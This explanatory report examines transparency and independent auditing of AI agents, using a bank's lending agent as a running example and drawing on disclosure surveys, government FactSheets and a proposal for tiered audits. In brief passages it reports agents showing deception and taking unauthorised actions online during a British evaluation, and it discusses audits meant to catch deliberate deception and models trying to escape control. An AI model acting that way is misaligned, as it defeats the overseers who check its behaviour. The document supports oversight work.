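If one company controlled every part of an agent, responsibility would be clearer, but power would be more concentrated. Almost all the agents outside China already depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a fault in one model could affect many products. This dependence also makes outside testing easier because testers can focus on a few models. They would still have to test each agent's harness.

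### What the Index says about high-stakes uses

The lending agent would not have qualified for the Index, because it does only one job and the public can't buy it. The Index also leaves out specialised legal agents and agents that companies build for internal use. It therefore provides little direct evidence about agents in banks, hospitals or power grids. A hospital might receive detailed test results under a confidential contract, or less information than the public gets about ChatGPT Agent.

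A company with an empty entry may still have tested its agent and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. But outsiders can't distinguish an agent with secret test results from an untested one, and they shouldn't give the developer credit for tests it hasn't disclosed.

### Later surveys

Surveys published since then have mostly covered models or simpler AI products, with similar results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of the models had one by the day of release. Because the count includes older models and treats minor releases like major ones, it may understate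 what these companies publish about their main models today.

Developers can also weaken their voluntary practices. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant survey for a buyer. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments use when they buy AI products. Two experts scored 39 forms completed by vendors, and the researchers interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Vendors explained fairly well what their products were for, and 16 forms got the top mark for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark.

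Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in "internal testing" but did not describe the tests. If the bank's vendor gave that answer, the bank couldn't tell whether the tests had included any freelancers.

### What builders gain and lose by showing more

In interviews with Naik and colleagues, people who build multi-agent systems said that transparency helps them find faults, lets others reproduce their results and gives auditors a record to follow. They said it can also help users decide when to rely on a system. One participant's team had tested replies that included an estimate of the model's confidence, which gave users some idea of how far to trust each answer.

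Showing more also has drawbacks. Building records and explanations into a system takes effort before anyone knows whether customers will want them. The records can be hard to use, too. One participant complained that agents "talk a lot", which makes it hard to keep track of what is going on.

Another participant described a "catch-22" in which businesses won't rely on these systems for long without transparency, but start to demand it only once they depend on them. At first, the participant said, businesses mainly want proof that a system works. This is one person's view, from interviews at a single company, but it fits another participant's remark that people usually don't care until something concerns them.

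It is a mistake to put off keeping an agent's records. If the bank started saving shortened credit reports in March, that would not help a woman whose loan the agent refused in February. The bank can produce explanations and dashboards later from a good log. Naik and colleagues similarly suggest building in some basic transparency from the start and adding ways to investigate when something fails.

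Vendors also have commercial reasons to fill in forms selectively. The FactSheets appear in a searchable public registry, and some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they treated the form as advertising. One vendor answered the question about performance by reporting how much time its product saved in writing reports. Customers will want to know that, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

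### Who can check a claim

Suppose the vendor says that the lending agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of applicants. How thoroughly anyone can check this claim depends on their access.

| Who checks | What they can get | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The published claim | See whether the vendor states how many cases it tested and how it defined a wrong refusal |
| The bank | A trial version and the vendor's answers to questions | Run its own past applications through the agent and have loan officers review the refusals |
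| An independent auditor | Confidential access to code, logs, test data and staff | Repeat the vendor's tests, add harder cases and confirm that the tested version is the one in use |
| A regulator | Information that several companies must provide by law | Compare error rates between banks and penalise a false claim |

The public can check more about products that anyone can buy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models had the worst results. Government testers can also find undocumented behaviour. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that a British evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

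The bank's own test is probably the best value for money, because it uses real applicants and the bank can repeat it after each update. But the bank may not want to look closely for discrimination in its own lending, which is a good reason to involve an outsider as well.

### What an auditor needs besides documents

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security. Their proposal concerns whole companies, but an auditor of the lending agent would need much the same things:

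- **The working system.** The auditor should be able to run tests that the vendor can't see, or the vendor could adjust the agent to pass them.
- **Proof of the version.** The auditor has to confirm that the bank uses the same model, harness and settings that the auditor tested.
- **Internal records.** These include incident reports, risk assessments and notes of important decisions.
- **Conversations with staff.** An engineer may remember why the harness keeps only nine pages of a credit report, even if nobody wrote it down.
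- **A response to refusals.** If a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

The auditor should also choose which cases to examine. If the vendor picked 50 traces, they might all contain short credit reports, and the auditor would never discover the page limit.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The costs are loose estimates for audits of leading AI developers.

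| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in the documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Carelessness; test results that the company selected because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
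| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

As of January 2026, no existing audit went beyond level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. An audit of one lending agent would be much narrower and should cost less, but level 1 would be a poor choice for it because auditors at that level largely accept the company's own statements. They might never learn that the harness shortens credit reports.

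An audit can also go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each result to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse if one of them changes. The lending agent's result should lapse if the vendor changes the page limit, but not if the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt. Many changes fall between these two, and experts have not agreed which should require a new audit.

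Cotra worries that people are discussing verification and audits before the science can support them. AI companies seldom make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for audits of the leading developers, but less so for audits of the lending agent, because loan officers can review 1,000 refusals and count the mistakes. They may disagree about some applicants, but they have a much clearer idea of what to look for.

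An auditor also depends on the records the agent leaves. Nian and colleagues consider publicly available agent software "audit-blind" by default, although their evidence is indirect.

### Who pays the auditor

Charities and the AI companies themselves currently pay for most outside assessments. A company can influence an auditor it pays even if the contract doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor may hope for more work or need access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients slid into "rubber stamping".

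Finance offers the best evidence on how to reduce the problem, since listed companies have for decades had to publish audited accounts. Their auditors face limits on consulting for the companies they audit and on relying too heavily on one client, often with a threshold of 10% or 15% of their fees. Research has found that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect auditors. But the board existed when the 2008 crisis began, so compulsory audits with an official overseer can still fail.

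Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and the businesses that buy AI products. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk.

That argument is weaker for lending. An insurer cares about harm that leads to claims, and an applicant who never learns of the agent's mistake is unlikely to file one. Banks that use the same agent could share the cost of an audit. If it cost $600,000, 20 banks would pay $30,000 each. They would want to know about faults in the vendor's software but would be less keen to pay someone to find discrimination in their own decisions. A fund run by the regulator looks best for that part of the audit.

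Audits are limited by the number of qualified auditors as well as by money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of leading AI models. If Illinois and other governments require more audits before there are enough qualified auditors, the audits may be quick and superficial.

### Trade secrets

One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would not want to put its methods on a FactSheet because "that's our edge". Another feared that competitors could use a freedom-of-information request to obtain anything it wrote to a public agency. Both concerns are reasonable, especially for a small company whose main asset is a well-designed harness.

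Developers can justify keeping some details from the public, but not from everyone. Companies considering a merger already let selected outsiders study confidential files in controlled "clean rooms". In AI, the non-profit METR has read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could read a summary of an audit, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full report. Technical methods that protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests are less mature and have so far been tried only on small systems.

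Protecting trade secrets also explains less of the missing information than vendors suggest. A competitor couldn't copy the lending agent by learning that it wrongly refused 6 of 1,000 test applicants. The 18 vendors that named a measure but didn't report the number could have done so without revealing their methods.

Vendors sometimes don't have the information a buyer asks for. Several had built their products on another company's model and could not find out what data it was trained on. A buyer should accept "we don't know" and either ask the model's developer or treat the gap as a risk when choosing between products.

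### Too much information, and forms that nobody checks

Publishing more can make a system harder to understand. Officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that their agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers, and one official said they cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Naik and colleagues add that different readers' needs can conflict, because details that help a developer may confuse a user, while a simple summary may omit what an auditor needs.

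This is a good reason not to send everyone the same document, but it doesn't justify collecting less information. The bank can write a one-page letter from a detailed trace but can't recreate the trace from the letter. The summary should say where the details are and who may see them, so that an applicant's lawyer or a consumer group knows what to request.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The coalition of governments behind the FactSheet mainly checks whether vendors have completed the form, and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers. Many agencies look for familiar information security certificates instead. HubSpot has these certificates, but they don't show how often a Breeze agent makes a mistake.

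Making disclosure compulsory doesn't solve this by itself. US federal agencies are required to publish inventories of their AI systems, for example, but the inventories are incomplete. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether more specific rules work better, such as New York City's requirement that audits of hiring software calculate the ratio between groups' selection rates. Companies would find it harder to replace a required number with a slogan, though they may neglect whatever the number doesn't measure.

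The FactSheets did help when officials treated them as the start of a conversation. One official said a vendor had given imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't expect a trap. A bank could use its vendor's form in the same way. If the vendor writes that the agent is 90% accurate, the bank should ask how many applications were in the test, how many came from freelancers and how many included a credit report longer than nine pages.
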